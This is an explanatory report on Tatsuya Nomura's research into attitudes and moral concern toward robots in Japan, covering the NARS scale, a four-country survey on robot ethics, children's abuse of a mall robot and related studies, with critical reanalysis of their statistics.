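# Tatsuya Nomura's research on moral concern for robots and robot rights in Japan

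## Who Nomura is and what his studies of moral concern ask

Tatsuya Nomura (野村竜也) is a Japanese researcher in human-robot interaction, the study of how people behave toward robots and what they think of them. He is a professor at Ryukoku University in Otsu, near Kyoto. Most of his work uses questionnaires and small experiments to study everyday matters, such as how nervous a robot makes people, whether they expect to trust it, and whether they want it to look male or female. Since 2014 he has also studied, in a handful of talks and short papers, whether people treat robots as beings that can be wronged. His better-known work on attitudes is easy to mistake for evidence on this question.

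### Career and publications

Nomura has a background in pure mathematics and research related to commercial manufacturing, and has worked on robots and AI for more than 20 years, according to *Do robots need gender?* (2024), Ryukoku University's interview with him. The earliest paper in dblp's *Tatsuya Nomura*, his entry in a computer science bibliography, dates from 1995 and is about genetic algorithms, a search method modelled on natural selection. A 2001 paper applies category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, to autopoiesis, the idea that living systems continually produce themselves. His first papers on machines in mental therapy date from 2003. By 2004 he had moved from Hannan University to Ryukoku, according to NII's *Nomura Tatsuya*, his record in the research-grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. His own site, *Welcome to Tatsuya Nomura's Home Page*,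 last updated in December 2025, still lists him there as a professor with a doctorate in engineering.

Much of his next work was building psychological scales, which are sets of statements that people rate and researchers then score. The most relevant here is the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS), published in 2006. He and his colleagues also published a measure of anxiety toward robots that year and a questionnaire on the acceptance of humanoid robots in 2012. In 2016 he and Takayuki Kanda, his most frequent collaborator, published a scale of rapport expectation, which measures how much a person expects to form a trusting relationship with a robot.

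Since 2020 his main subject has been gender. NII lists him as the leader of two successive grants on gender and human-robot coexistence, for 2020–2021 and 2022–2023, and his surveys from those years mostly concern which gender people expect a robot in a given job to have. According to the Ryukoku interview, people around him had rejected the topic as too complicated.

Work on the moral treatment of robots takes up very little of this output. Another online bibliography, in its entry *Tatsuya Nomura*, lists at least 74 papers from 1995 to 2025, and only three of the titles concern it. With the talks in NII's record added, the list by date is as follows:

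- **May 2014.** An invited talk in Hong Kong on how people think when they face "robot ethics", drawing on social surveys.
- **December 2014 and March 2015.** A Japanese conference talk and then a two-page paper, *Why Do Children Abuse Robots?*, on children who abused a robot.
- **April 2015.** A talk at the University of Kent comparing public opinion on robot ethics in Japan, the United States, Germany and France.
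- **2018.** *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots*, an experiment in which 25 students in Japan interacted with a robot and then learned of its disposal.
- **2019.** *Measurement of Moral Concern for Robots* (2019), a two-page paper on a new scale, which Nomura, Kanda and the psychologist Sachie Yamada tried out on 200 people online.

Kanda co-authored all three papers. The longest, from 2018, is six pages long and has "preliminary" in its title. These are early studies by a small group, and they provide weaker evidence than a large, repeated study could.

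### Four questions about one kick

Suppose a woman dislikes robots, avoids the one that greets customers in her local shop, and wishes the owner would get rid of it. She then sees a man kick it, and she objects. Whether she likes robots, whether she feels moral concern for them, whether she would grant them rights, and whether robots have moral standing are separate questions. A questionnaire that settles one may have no bearing on the others.

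Liking covers a person's comfort with robots and wish for their company. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (2026), a study of reactions to robot abuse, measured how close participants were willing to get to a robot. Their willingness varied with the kind of closeness, averaging 5.72 for standing next to a robot but only 3.24 for accepting one as a buddy. The researchers asked separately whether the robot's treatment was morally acceptable and how participants would have reacted had the victim been an animal. In *Religion-Related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, Ikari, Sato and colleagues also distinguished liking from moral concern. Earlier research had connected religion-related values with people's preference for robots and familiarity with them, but they treated the effect of those values on moral care as an open question.

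Moral concern is a person's disposition to care how others treat an entity. The woman in the shop seems to have some, since she spoke up for a machine she would rather not be near. But her objection doesn't prove it, because she may have been thinking of the shop's property, the children watching, or the character of a man who would kick something defenseless. *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) allows for the last of these by collecting judgments of the human actor's prudence, justice, courage and temperance, as well as of how permissible an action toward a robot is. Someone could rate the man in the shop low on temperance without caring about the robot.

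Robot rights are moral or legal claims that robots might hold against others, such as a claim against cruel treatment. Someone who feels moral concern for a robot may well not grant it rights. Similarly, most people would object to a stranger slashing a painting, but few would say the painting had a claim against him. A legislator might also support a legal ban on abusing robots while feeling nothing for them, purely because abuse makes the people who commit it more callous.

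An entity has moral standing when its treatment matters morally for its own sake. The moral standing at issue in the story is the robot's, if it has any. Philosophers call an entity that can be wronged a moral patient and one that can do wrong a moral agent. A newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. The woman's reaction does not settle whether the kick wronged the robot, because either she or the man could be mistaken.

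Surveys about the moral status of artificial entities measure opinion, however many people they ask. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review, covers five papers with surveys on whether artificial entities might plausibly warrant moral consideration in the future. Agreement ranged from 9.4% to 70%. The surveys differed in wording, in participants' nationality and in how researchers recruited them (one source of respondents was the World Transhumanist Association), and the reviewers could not identify a general trend.

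Some philosophers would narrow this gap between what people think and what robots are owed. Nemura (根村, 2023), in *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where is robot ethics heading?"), argues that the concepts of moral agent and moral patient do not rest on any underlying substance but take shape in concrete situations, as living and non-living things interact. On a view like this, what happens between people and robots in the shop bears directly on the robot's status. It is less clear that questionnaire answers do, because one person rating items on a form is very different from an interaction.

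### What NARS measures

NARS measures people's dislike of robots. Nomura introduced it with Kato, Kanda and Suzuki in *Measurement of negative attitudes toward robots* (2006) to measure the attitudes and emotions that may keep people from interacting with robots built for communication.

Nomura, Kanda and colleagues list all 14 statements in a chapter from the same year, *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction*. Respondents rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and the researchers add up the ratings within each of three subscales.

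| Subscale | Items | Score range | Sample item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situations of interaction with robots | 6 | 6–30 | "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot." |
| Social influence of robots | 5 | 5–25 | "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children." |
| Emotions in interaction with robots | 3 | 3–15 | "I would feel relaxed talking with robots." |

A higher score means a more negative attitude. The three statements on emotions are friendly, so the researchers reverse their ratings before adding them. A rating of 2 counts as 4, and a rating of 1 as 5. If the woman in the shop agreed with every hostile statement and disagreed with every friendly one, but never strongly, she would score 24, 20 and 12, well toward the negative end of all three subscales. For comparison, the 38 Japanese students in the chapter's experiment averaged about 13 on the interaction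 subscale.

The man who kicked the robot could fill in the same form. He may be at ease around robots, happy to use one at work, and unworried about what they will do to society. If he strongly disagreed with all six interaction statements, he would score 6 on them, the lowest possible score. He would rank on NARS as far better disposed toward robots than the woman who tried to stop him, and the ranking would be right about what NARS measures. But none of the 14 statements is about whether harming a robot is wrong, so the scores would not reflect his kick or her objection.

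Moral concern could even raise a respondent's score on some items. One social-influence item is "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions." One respondent might agree out of fear of such robots, and another because a robot with emotions could suffer when people kick it. Both answers add the same number of points to the negative total.

In the chapter's experiment, run in December 2005, each student went alone into a room with Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 cm tall. The researchers timed how long the student took to speak to it, to answer it, and to touch it when it asked. Students who scored higher on the scale's interaction subscale took longer to start talking, though the scores explained only about a tenth of the variation. Those who worried more about robots' social influence touched Robovie sooner, which is harder to explain as simple avoidance, but that result is based on only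 26 people. The researchers also tested four behaviours in the whole sample and again in men and women separately. With that many tests on groups this small, some of the significant results may be due to chance. The firmest finding was a correlation of 0.67 between the interaction subscale and the students' general anxiety just before the session, so much of what the subscale measures may be general anxiety.

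Researchers still use NARS in this way. In *Point of View* (2026), only the interaction subscale predicted how sociable participants found an encounter with a robot, and none of the three subscales predicted how disturbing they found it.

The emotions subscale, which might seem the most relevant to moral concern because it touches on friendship with robots, is the least reliable of the three. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007), a study of 467 people from seven countries co-authored by Nomura, reports figures from earlier Japanese research for internal consistency, a measure of how closely the items in a subscale are related, where 1 is perfect. The interaction and social subscales each reached 0.78 and the emotions subscale 0.65. When the same people filled in the form twice, their two emotions scores correlated at only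 0.54. Low figures are not surprising for a subscale with three items. Bartneck and colleagues also give "I would feel relaxed talking with robots" as an example of the interaction subscale, while the 2006 chapter puts it under emotions, and they average the ratings while the chapter adds them. It therefore helps to check the scoring before comparing NARS results across papers.

Among the 144 participants in their study who had played with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, those who owned one had no better attitudes toward robots on NARS than those who did not. Yet Nomura says in the Ryukoku interview that the first owners were intensely attached to their Aibos, and that some hold a funeral for the robot when it can no longer be repaired. The owners he describes are not the study's participants, and a funeral may express grief more than moral concern. Still, an owner could mourn one robot dog and remain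 uneasy about robots in general, and NARS would measure only the unease.

Nomura, Kanda and Yamada designed the 2019 scale to measure whether respondents believe that a robot has moral standing and should receive care and protection. NARS, by then 13 years old, presumably did not already measure this. Respondents can hold the belief whether or not any robot has moral standing.

### Nomura's own position

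Nomura says little in the Ryukoku interview about what anyone owes to robots. He calls for a broad "robot ethics" that would use the knowledge of all academic disciplines to think through the nature of robots and people's relationships with them. He says people tend to file robots and AI under science, which he considers a mistake because the complexity of the issues around robots "is the complexity of human society".

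Nomura's examples concern duties to other people, whom the design of a robot or AI can harm. Designers who try to make a robot feel "natural" to as many users as possible may reproduce the majority's stereotypes about men and women. He wants developers to be able to explain their choices. He recalls a young researcher who made a guide AI look like a high-school girl because the production software happened to offer that design.

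Nomura comes closest to the moral status of robots when he discusses affection. He reports that some critics consider one-sided love for a robot unhealthy because robots are inorganic objects. He neither endorses nor rejects this criticism, but he thinks it raises questions that science alone cannot answer. He asks whether humans and robots, being different, can really know each other's feelings, and whether the relationship would become mutual if robots with programmed consciousness appeared. He leaves the second question open, though it matters for moral standing because a conscious robot would be a much stronger candidate for a moral patient than the machine in the shop.

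Nomura has taken no known public position on robot rights in English or Japanese. The interview contains no argument for or against them, and no title in either bibliography includes the word "rights". Both advocates and sceptics of robot rights can use his data.

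## What Japanese respondents say about robots and ethics

*General Republics’ Opinions on Robot Ethics* (2015) compares what people in Japan, the United States, Germany and France wrote when Nomura asked them to think about robots and ethics together. He concluded that the Japanese respondents took the subject more seriously than the others and were more inclined to restrict robots. His tables support the first conclusion reasonably well, but on closer examination they give little support to the second.

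### Three open questions in four countries

In January and February 2013, the survey company Rakuten Research recruited 100 people in their 20s to 60s in each country, half of them women. They answered online, in their own words. Nomura asked what they imagined on hearing "robots" and "ethics" together, what ethical problems would arise as robots spread through society, and how to solve them. He defined neither word because he wanted people's first associations.

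Two coders sorted each answer into categories. They first worked independently on 40 respondents per country and measured their agreement with kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect agreement). Kappa ranged from 0.65 for the type of solution to 0.92 for mentions of unemployment. They then settled every answer by discussion. The second coder for the Japanese answers was a different person from the second coder for the English ones, which included translations from German and French, so some of the gap between Japan and the other countries could come from the coding.

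| Question | Answer | Japan | USA | Germany | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First image | Nothing concrete | 18 | 30 | 41 | 21 |
| | Science fiction | 21 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| | Other, mostly worries | 61 | 55 | 49 | 74 |
| Problems | Unemployment | 13 | 23 | 18 | 36 |
| | Crime or war | 15 | 16 | 3 | 3 |
| | Other problems | 66 | 35 | 53 | 40 |
| | None named | 6 | 26 | 27 | 21 |
| Solutions | Restrict robots | 52 | 43 | 43 | 30 |
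| | Other, or no idea | 42 | 31 | 30 | 49 |

Japan stands out most for how many respondents named a problem at all. In Japan 94 people did, compared with 79 in France, 74 in the United States and 73 in Germany. This may reflect the seriousness Nomura describes, but it could also be that the Japanese panel was more conscientious about filling in text boxes. French respondents worried most about jobs.

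Nomura chose Germany and France because Germany was defeated in the Second World War and France was a victor, and that history might have shaped opinions of military robots. Crime and war came up three times in each country. People raised the subject more often in Japan and the United States, which were also on opposite sides of the war.

Nomura did not ask about robot rights or how people should treat robots. His two specific categories of problem, unemployment and crime or war, both concern harm to people. Someone who worried that owners would mistreat their robots would have been counted under "other problems", along with everyone who worried about accidents, and the published counts do not separate them. So the survey cannot show how many Japanese respondents would have granted robots rights. Not mentioning robot rights would also be poor evidence of opposing them, since people seldom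 bring up an idea they haven't been asked about.

A respondent's wish to restrict robots is also a poor guide to whether they feel moral concern for them. Nomura quotes one answer, "Don't give robots the ability of 'think'", which could come from fear of robots that think or from concern for them. The NARS item on robots with emotions is ambiguous in the same way.

### Do the Japanese want more restrictions?

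Across the four countries, 168 of the 400 respondents (42%) proposed restricting what robots can do or where people use them, sometimes by law. The share was higher in Japan, at 52%.

To judge whether a gap of 10 is more than chance, Nomura used a residual analysis. It divides the gap by the amount such a gap would typically vary if country had no effect:

(52 − 42) / √(42 × 0.75 × 0.58) ≈ 2.3

Here 0.75 is the share of respondents who live outside Japan, and 0.58 is the share who did not propose restrictions. A result above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant. The same calculation gives about −2.8 for France and 0.2 for both the United States and Germany.

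Some respondents could not be counted as favouring restriction, because the coders put everyone who had named no problem into a separate category on the third question. This affected only 6 Japanese respondents, compared with 26 Americans, 27 Germans and 21 French.

A recalculation from Nomura's tables, limited to people who did name a problem, gives a different ranking:

| Country | Named a problem | Of these, proposed restrictions | Share |
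|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 94 | 52 | 55% |
| USA | 74 | 43 | 58% |
| Germany | 73 | 43 | 59% |
| France | 79 | 30 | 38% |

Japan's residual drops from 2.3 to about 0.7, well within chance. France's stays at about −3.0.

Both calculations are correct. More people in the Japanese sample brought up restrictions because more of them saw a problem. Among those who saw a problem, Japanese respondents were no more likely than Americans or Germans to bring up restrictions, and France was the exception. Nomura describes the differences as superficial and the samples as too small to generalize from, and the coders agreed least on this question.

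### Is Japan distinctive?

Studies of how much people like robots give little consistent support to the Japanese reputation for loving them. The better evidence of a difference between Japanese and other respondents comes from studies of how people think robots should be treated.

In the seven-country study by Bartneck and colleagues, which used NARS, Americans had the least negative attitudes toward interacting with robots, averaging 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5. The British averaged 1.67, the Japanese 1.75, the Germans 2.10 and the Mexicans 3.64, though only 21 Mexicans took part. The difference between the Japanese and American averages, about 0.4 standard deviations, was not significant. By a calculation from the published test statistics, country accounted for about 14% of the variation in interaction scores after allowing for the other factors in the analysis, and for only 3% to 4% on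 the other two subscales.

Recruitment matters a good deal here because about half of the participants came from online communities for Aibo, and these people were more positive about robots. They made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one. The paper's breakdown by community has its labels out of order. If the labels are rearranged so that the figures reproduce each country's overall average, the Japanese outside the Aibo communities rank near the middle, despite Japan's reputation for loving robots. They are third most favourable of seven on interaction and fifth on the social influence of robots.

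Surveys comparing Japanese and British attitudes to humanoid robots have produced opposite results. *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome* (2011), by Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues including Nomura, surveyed 335 people and found the British less negative than the Japanese. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (2015), by Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn, found the reverse. It surveyed 100 people in each country in early 2014, half in their 20s and half in their 50s, and controlled the sampling more strictly than their previous work had.

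The British scored higher than the Japanese on negative feelings, which covered concerns such as job losses and laziness, and nationality explained about 11% of the variation. It explained only 0.2% on positive expectations and 0.3% on a third subscale, which includes the statement that developing humanoid robots is "blasphemous". If a Christian heritage made the British warier of humanoids, there should be a clearer difference on that third subscale. Scores were also unrelated to how connected people felt to religion, although a single question is a crude measure of that.

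Unlike these studies, a 2023 study by Ikari and colleagues measured moral concern. It also had far more participants, 1,979 in Japan and 1,802 in the United States. The researchers took 13 short descriptions of someone hurting or insulting a victim and made the victim a robot. In one, a person keeps firing a pellet gun at a robot in the woods. In another, a person tells a robot that it is too ugly to stand at the entrance. Participants first saw pictures of three humanoid robots, then rated each act from completely acceptable to completely unacceptable.

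Japanese respondents judged the acts more harshly than Americans did, by 0.54 standard deviations. If scores in both countries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Japanese respondent would be stricter than a randomly chosen American about 65% of the time. General empathy does not explain the difference, because the Americans reported more empathy, and empathic people in both countries were more protective of robots.

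This is the best evidence that moral concern for robots is higher in Japan, but Ikari and colleagues did not ask about the same acts with human victims. Some of the difference may therefore come from stricter views on cruelty or bad manners in general.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had people play games for small sums of money with other humans or with AI programs that had no robot bodies. In one game, a first player chose whether to trust the second. If so, the second could either share, giving each player 70 points, or take 100 points and leave the first with none. When an AI had trusted them, 56% of second players in Japan shared, compared with 34% in the United States. When a human had trusted them, 66% and 75% shared, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

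After exploiting a cooperative AI, participants in Japan also felt more guilt than those in the United States, averaging 2.5 and 0.7 respectively on a scale from 0 to 6. The AI's points benefited nobody, and participants had no reason to think they did.

The study by Karpus and colleagues suggests that Japanese players exploited AI less than Americans did, although a second game, in which both players chose at once, did not show this clearly. The researchers' stronger conclusion, that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, goes too far. Japanese players cooperated somewhat less with AI than with people, and the researchers estimated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference of that size. They suggest that the Japanese may be readier to see artificial agents as moral patients, but call this speculation. Japanese players may instead have worried about their reputation,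 or pictured a person behind the program.

### The animism explanation

A popular explanation for Japanese warmth toward robots is animism, the belief that objects and natural things have souls or spirits. The anthropologist Tadao Umesao argued in a 1973 lecture that the gods who once lived in plants and animals had moved into buildings, machines and tools. He pointed to the New Year decorations people hung on their cars and the rice cakes they offered to their televisions.

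In an interview with Ryukoku University, Nomura said of the Japanese love of robots, "We don't know exactly why." He said that people attribute it to animism, "but there is no data to support this".

Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and robots"), makes a fuller case against the theory, arguing that it conflates believing that an artefact has a soul, a mind or a life of its own with being friendly toward the artefact. Someone who slaps a faulty television is treating it like a living thing, but not in a friendly way. Japanese folklore also has old tools that acquire spirits and then curse people.

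Kureha finds some support for the first attitude. In two earlier surveys, Japanese students were more likely than European or American students to say that lifeless things can have souls. Kureha finds very little support for the second, citing four international comparisons, two co-authored by Nomura. Japanese respondents were friendlier in only one of the four, and that difference disappeared when the researchers measured automatic associations instead of stated opinions.

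Kureha also doubts that the Japanese have traditionally lived in harmony with nature, a tradition said to explain their friendliness toward robots. Historians describe centuries of heavy logging. According to one account Kureha cites, Japan's forests survived the shortages of the early modern period because the shogunate and villages rationed timber for practical reasons.

Data from Ikari and colleagues, published after Kureha's article, complicate both parts of this conclusion. They found greater moral concern for robots in Japan, where Kureha had found no special friendliness toward them. Both results can be right, because moral concern and friendliness are different things. Ikari and colleagues also found no difference in animism between the two countries, whose averages were 0.02 standard deviations apart.

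That second result counts against the animism explanation, because greater animism cannot be what makes the Japanese more protective of robots if they are no more animistic than Americans. However, the researchers left out the part of their animism questionnaire about divinity in nature because it was so closely tied to Shinto, Japan's traditional religion. The Japanese might well have scored higher than Americans on that part.

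The relationship between animism and moral concern did differ between countries. The table shows the change in moral concern, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait, holding age, gender, empathy and several other factors constant. Anthropocentrism here means regarding humans as the most important and most advanced beings.

| Trait | USA | Japan |
|---|---|---|
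| Religious belief | −0.07 | +0.08 |
| Anthropocentrism | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Animism | −0.07 | +0.19 |

Within Japan, people who feel that things have something like a soul also object more to the mistreatment of robots, though the link is modest and may not be causal. Nomura's remark that there is "no data" is therefore too strong, at least for moral concern. It still holds for the question he was discussing, which was why Japan differs from other countries.

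Ikari and colleagues favor anthropocentrism as the main explanation for the national difference, since Americans scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on it. But it seems to explain only a small part of the difference. Multiplying 0.34 by the American figure of 0.22 gives about 0.07, roughly a seventh of the 0.54 gap between the countries, and the Japanese figure would give less. Even these estimates assume that anthropocentrism causes the lower concern.

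Animism may matter more as a way of talking about robots. For *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a Stanford master's thesis, Gray (2026) interviewed Japanese researchers, company founders and robot owners. They often brought up Shinto spirits, Buddhist compassion and friendly cartoon robots to explain why they were receptive to machines. Gray treats these references as "cultural vocabularies" that particular communities use to justify their work, not as proof of a single Japanese worldview. The interviewees were enthusiasts, so their views cannot be generalized to Japan as a whole.

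One of Gray's interviewees, a retirement-age man in Tokyo, lives with a LOVOT, a small robot built for affection. When Gray asked whether it had a heart or soul, he said he felt it did, then added that he understood this heart to be the work of a computer. His answer would be hard to place on the numbered scale of an animism questionnaire.

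## How people treat a robot: children's abuse and a discarded machine

Two of Nomura's studies come closer than a questionnaire can to showing how people behave with a robot in front of them. In one, children in a shopping mall insulted, blocked and hit a robot. Most of those he and his colleagues interviewed described it as humanlike, so seeing a robot that way does not guarantee kindness to it. In the other, students met a robot and then learned of its disposal. Those who expected a closer relationship with it were more inclined to think of it as a moral other, roughly something that people can treat fairly or unfairly. This study was too small to establish much about what produces moral concern.

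### The children at the mall

An operator remotely controlled the robot, Robovie 2, in an Osaka mall. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*, it politely asked anyone in its way to step aside and moved in the opposite direction if they refused. Some children kept blocking it. One called it an idiot eight times, and a couple of times a child hit its head with a bottle.

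*Why do children abuse robots?* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2016), the full version of the two-page 2015 conference paper, describes three forms of abuse: insults, repeated obstruction, and physical attacks such as kicks and punches. The researchers interviewed only children whose abuse was serious, including physical contact. In 13 days they obtained 23 valid interviews with children aged 5 to 9.

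Most of the children had abused the robot because they were curious about its reactions or because they enjoyed it. IEEE Spectrum reports that 74% described the robot as humanlike and 13% as machine-like, which would be 17 and 3 of the 23. Half also believed that their behaviour was "stressful or painful" for the robot. The 2016 abstract makes the weaker claim that about half believed the robot could perceive the abuse, which a child could believe without thinking that it caused the robot stress or pain.

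Even on the stronger wording, these totals do not show exactly how many children thought the robot both humanlike and capable of distress. If 17 of the 23 children held the first belief and 11 or 12 held the second, at least 5 or 6 must have held both.

Thinking that the robot could suffer apparently did not stop those few children from hitting it. A child can believe that a robot has feelings without feeling moral concern for it. The robot's humanlike qualities may even have been part of the fun, because a child who wants to see a reaction needs a target that seems able to react. But the children may still have felt some concern for the robot, just as many children who hit a younger brother know that it hurts and would be upset if anyone else did it.

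The interviews cannot show whether seeing a robot as humanlike makes abuse more or less likely, because all 23 children had abused it. Children who left the robot alone might have called it humanlike just as often, or more often. The children were also questioned after the abuse, so a young child may not have wondered whether the robot was hurt until an adult asked, and may have said yes because that seemed to be the right answer.

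In a companion study, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues found that children abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. They programmed the robot to estimate its risk of abuse from how long an interaction had lasted, how many pedestrians were around, and whether those people were taller or shorter than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot headed for a taller person or a busier area. This reduced abuse in a real mall, according to the abstract quoted in Improbable Research's *Little Kids versus (slightly bigger) Robots* (2015). If an adult's presence is enough to stop a child from kicking the robot, the reason may be fear of a scolding more than the child's beliefs about the robot's feelings, which a nearby adult does not change.

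*Expressing Anger with Robot for Tackling the Onset of Robot Abuse* (2024) cites work by Yamada and colleagues, who found that robot abuse becomes very difficult to stop once many children have joined in. They suggested focusing on the first abusive act by a single child.

Nomura (2023) returned to the subject in *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction*, where he discussed abuse alongside a roughly opposite problem, children becoming addicted to communicating with robots. He considered how both could harm children and how adults and society should respond.

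### Adults who watch and adults who take part

Adults who watch other people abuse a robot often get angry, and a robot that walks on two legs seems to provoke more anger than one that looks like a spider. For *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos of about 35 seconds. In one, a person tore the legs off a spider-like robot one at a time. In the other two, people kicked or shoved either a simple two-legged robot or a full humanoid, making it stumble and fall.

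| Average score | Spider | Two-legged | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived humanness | 2.01 | 2.52 | 2.76 |
| Self-reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Self-reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions, detected by webcam | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Self-reported anger differed substantially between the spider and the two-legged robot, by about 0.6 standard deviations. The result for guilt is weaker. Yang and colleagues report significantly more guilt for both walking robots than for the spider, but their figures support this only for the two-legged one. For the humanoid, the gap was 0.45 points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.13 to 1.04, which includes zero.

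Human likeness may not fully explain the anger, because people's behavior also differed between the videos. Some viewers thought people were removing the spider's legs to test how well it coped with damage, but laughing while kicking a robot over looks less like a test. An experiment in which people did the same thing to each robot would better separate the effect of human likeness from that of the people's behavior.

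*Whether We Care, How We Reason* appears to analyse the same experiment, because its 201 participants have the same average age and numbers of men and women, so it does not count as a second confirmation. It does examine participants' written reasons more closely, grouping them by how far participants put care and fairness ahead of loyalty, authority and purity, which the researchers call "progressivism".

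Many who saw the more humanlike robots condemned the attackers' character. One asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Other participants felt sympathy for the robot but denied that anyone had done wrong. One viewer of the spider video called the treatment morally acceptable and added, "I still felt hurt seeing it, which I can't explain." Among the less progressive participants, those who saw the spider opposed special legal protections, while about 40% of those who saw a more humanlike robot supported some form of legal protection.

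The researchers conclude that human likeness determines whether people extend moral consideration to robots. The mall study suggests that this is too strong, since most of the children thought Robovie was humanlike and attacked it anyway. Adults may be kinder than children, but watching a robot being mistreated is also different from mistreating it. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* describes an experiment by Bartneck, Rosalia and others, modelled on Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which a robot played the student who receives electric shocks for mistakes. Every participant followed the experimenter's instructions up to the maximum of 450 volts.

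Empathy still seems to make some difference. *Understanding the neural mechanisms of empathy toward robots to shape future applications*, a review, cites research by Darling and colleagues in which people with more empathic concern for robots were more hesitant to strike one, though people who hesitate may still strike.

### Robovie in the closet

The three measures in Nomura's 2018 experiment match three scales from an earlier study of children, which Kanda also co-wrote. *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn et al., 2012) studied 90 children at the University of Washington, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, which a person secretly controlled. The child and robot shook hands, looked at an aquarium and played a guessing game. An experimenter then interrupted the game and told Robovie to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this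 was unfair and that it was scared of being alone in the dark, but the experimenter put it in anyway.

A 50-minute interview followed. The researchers built their scales from the answers, giving one point for each that clearly affirmed the robot's standing.

| Scale | Range | Sample views, with the share of children who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Mental other | 0–4 | Robovie is intelligent (79%); it has feelings (60%) |
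| Social other | 0–6 | Robovie can be a friend (77%); I could trust it with a secret (57%) |
| Moral other | 0–14 | Putting Robovie in the closet was not all right (54%); it should get paid for its work (42%); a person cannot sell it (11%) |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would not be all right to put a person in the closet, and none objected to putting a broom there. The researchers also applied a stricter test of moral reasoning, in which a child had to say the act was wrong, hold that it would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time, and give a reason based on fairness or welfare. By this test, 31% reasoned morally about Robovie and 74% about a person.

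Robovie may have influenced the children's answers. It had just told them that its treatment was unfair and frightening, and the researchers counted two kinds of reason as moral, fairness and welfare. Eighty-eight percent of the children agreed with its complaint about fairness. They might have said less in the robot's defense if it had not protested.

Children's scores on the three scales did not always match. Kahn and colleagues grouped children with similar answers and found 28 who rated Robovie highly as a mental and social other but only moderately as a moral one. Another 8 gave it high moral scores but moderate to low scores on the other two scales. A child can therefore believe that a robot has feelings and can be a friend, yet still doubt that people owe it much, which makes the behaviour at the mall less puzzling.

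The 15-year-olds averaged 5.60 out of 14 on the moral scale, compared with 8.59 for the two younger groups combined. The study included no adults, so it could not show whether scores keep falling after 15.

### The discarded robot

Nomura, Kazuki Otsubo and Kanda studied these questions with 25 university students in *Preliminary Investigation of Moral Expansiveness for Robots*. Each student met a robot that either did or did not behave in ways meant to build a relationship, and then heard about its disposal. The researchers assessed each student's moral expansiveness by how far the student reasoned about the robot as having mental states, as a social other and as a moral other.

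Students who expected more rapport with a robot scored higher on all three measures than those who expected less. Among those who expected less, students who met the relational robot scored higher than the rest on reasoning about it as a social other. The abstract reports no such difference for mental states or for the moral other. The full paper is available only to subscribers, and the abstract gives no averages, group sizes or effect sizes, but the design alone raises several problems.

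The researchers could randomly assign students to a robot, but not to a level of expected rapport. People who expect rapport probably differ from others in ways that also affect moral concern, and one likely difference is empathy. In a study of several kinds of robot, Nomura and Kanda (2016) found that people with more empathy for others tended to expect more rapport with robots. Ikari and colleagues found that empathic people were also more protective of robots. An empathic student could therefore score high on both expected rapport and moral concern without one causing the other.

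The scale of rapport expectation may also overlap with what it is meant to predict. *Connection Coordination Rapport CCR Scale* (2025), which introduces a rival measure, criticizes the 18-item scale for including items about hypothetical scenarios. Kahn's social scale also has hypothetical questions, such as whether a lonely child might like to spend time with Robovie. If the 2018 measure kept questions like these, it partly measured the same thing as the rapport scale, which is whether students expected a trusting relationship with the robot. The overlap is less of a concern for the moral questions.

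The timing of the scale also matters. In Nomura and Kanda's validation experiment, relational behaviour by a robot raised people's scores. If the 2018 students filled in the scale after meeting the robot, the relational robot would have moved some of them into the higher group. Those left in the lower group would be the students who scored low even after meeting a friendly robot, so they would not be comparable with the lower group who met the other robot. Measuring expectation before the meeting would avoid this problem.

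The sample was also small. Two kinds of robot and two levels of expectation make four groups, with about six students in each if they split evenly. A comparison of two groups of six has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is around 1.8 standard deviations, more than three times the gap in moral concern that Ikari and colleagues found between Japan and the United States. False positives are also a risk. A standard analysis of this design would test the effects of expectation, behaviour and their combination on each of three measures, nine tests in all. If the tests were independent and no real effects existed, there would be a 37% chance of at least one significant result. The first finding, which appeared on all three measures, is harder to attribute to chance than the second, which appeared on one measure in half the sample.

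The groups were so small that an effect of friendliness on moral reasoning could easily have gone undetected. The second finding is therefore weak evidence that friendliness makes a robot seem like company without making it seem like something people can wrong, although the 28 children with high social and moderate moral scores thought of Robovie in roughly that way. The students with higher expectations may also have scored near the top of the social measure whichever robot they met, which would hide any effect of its behaviour on them.

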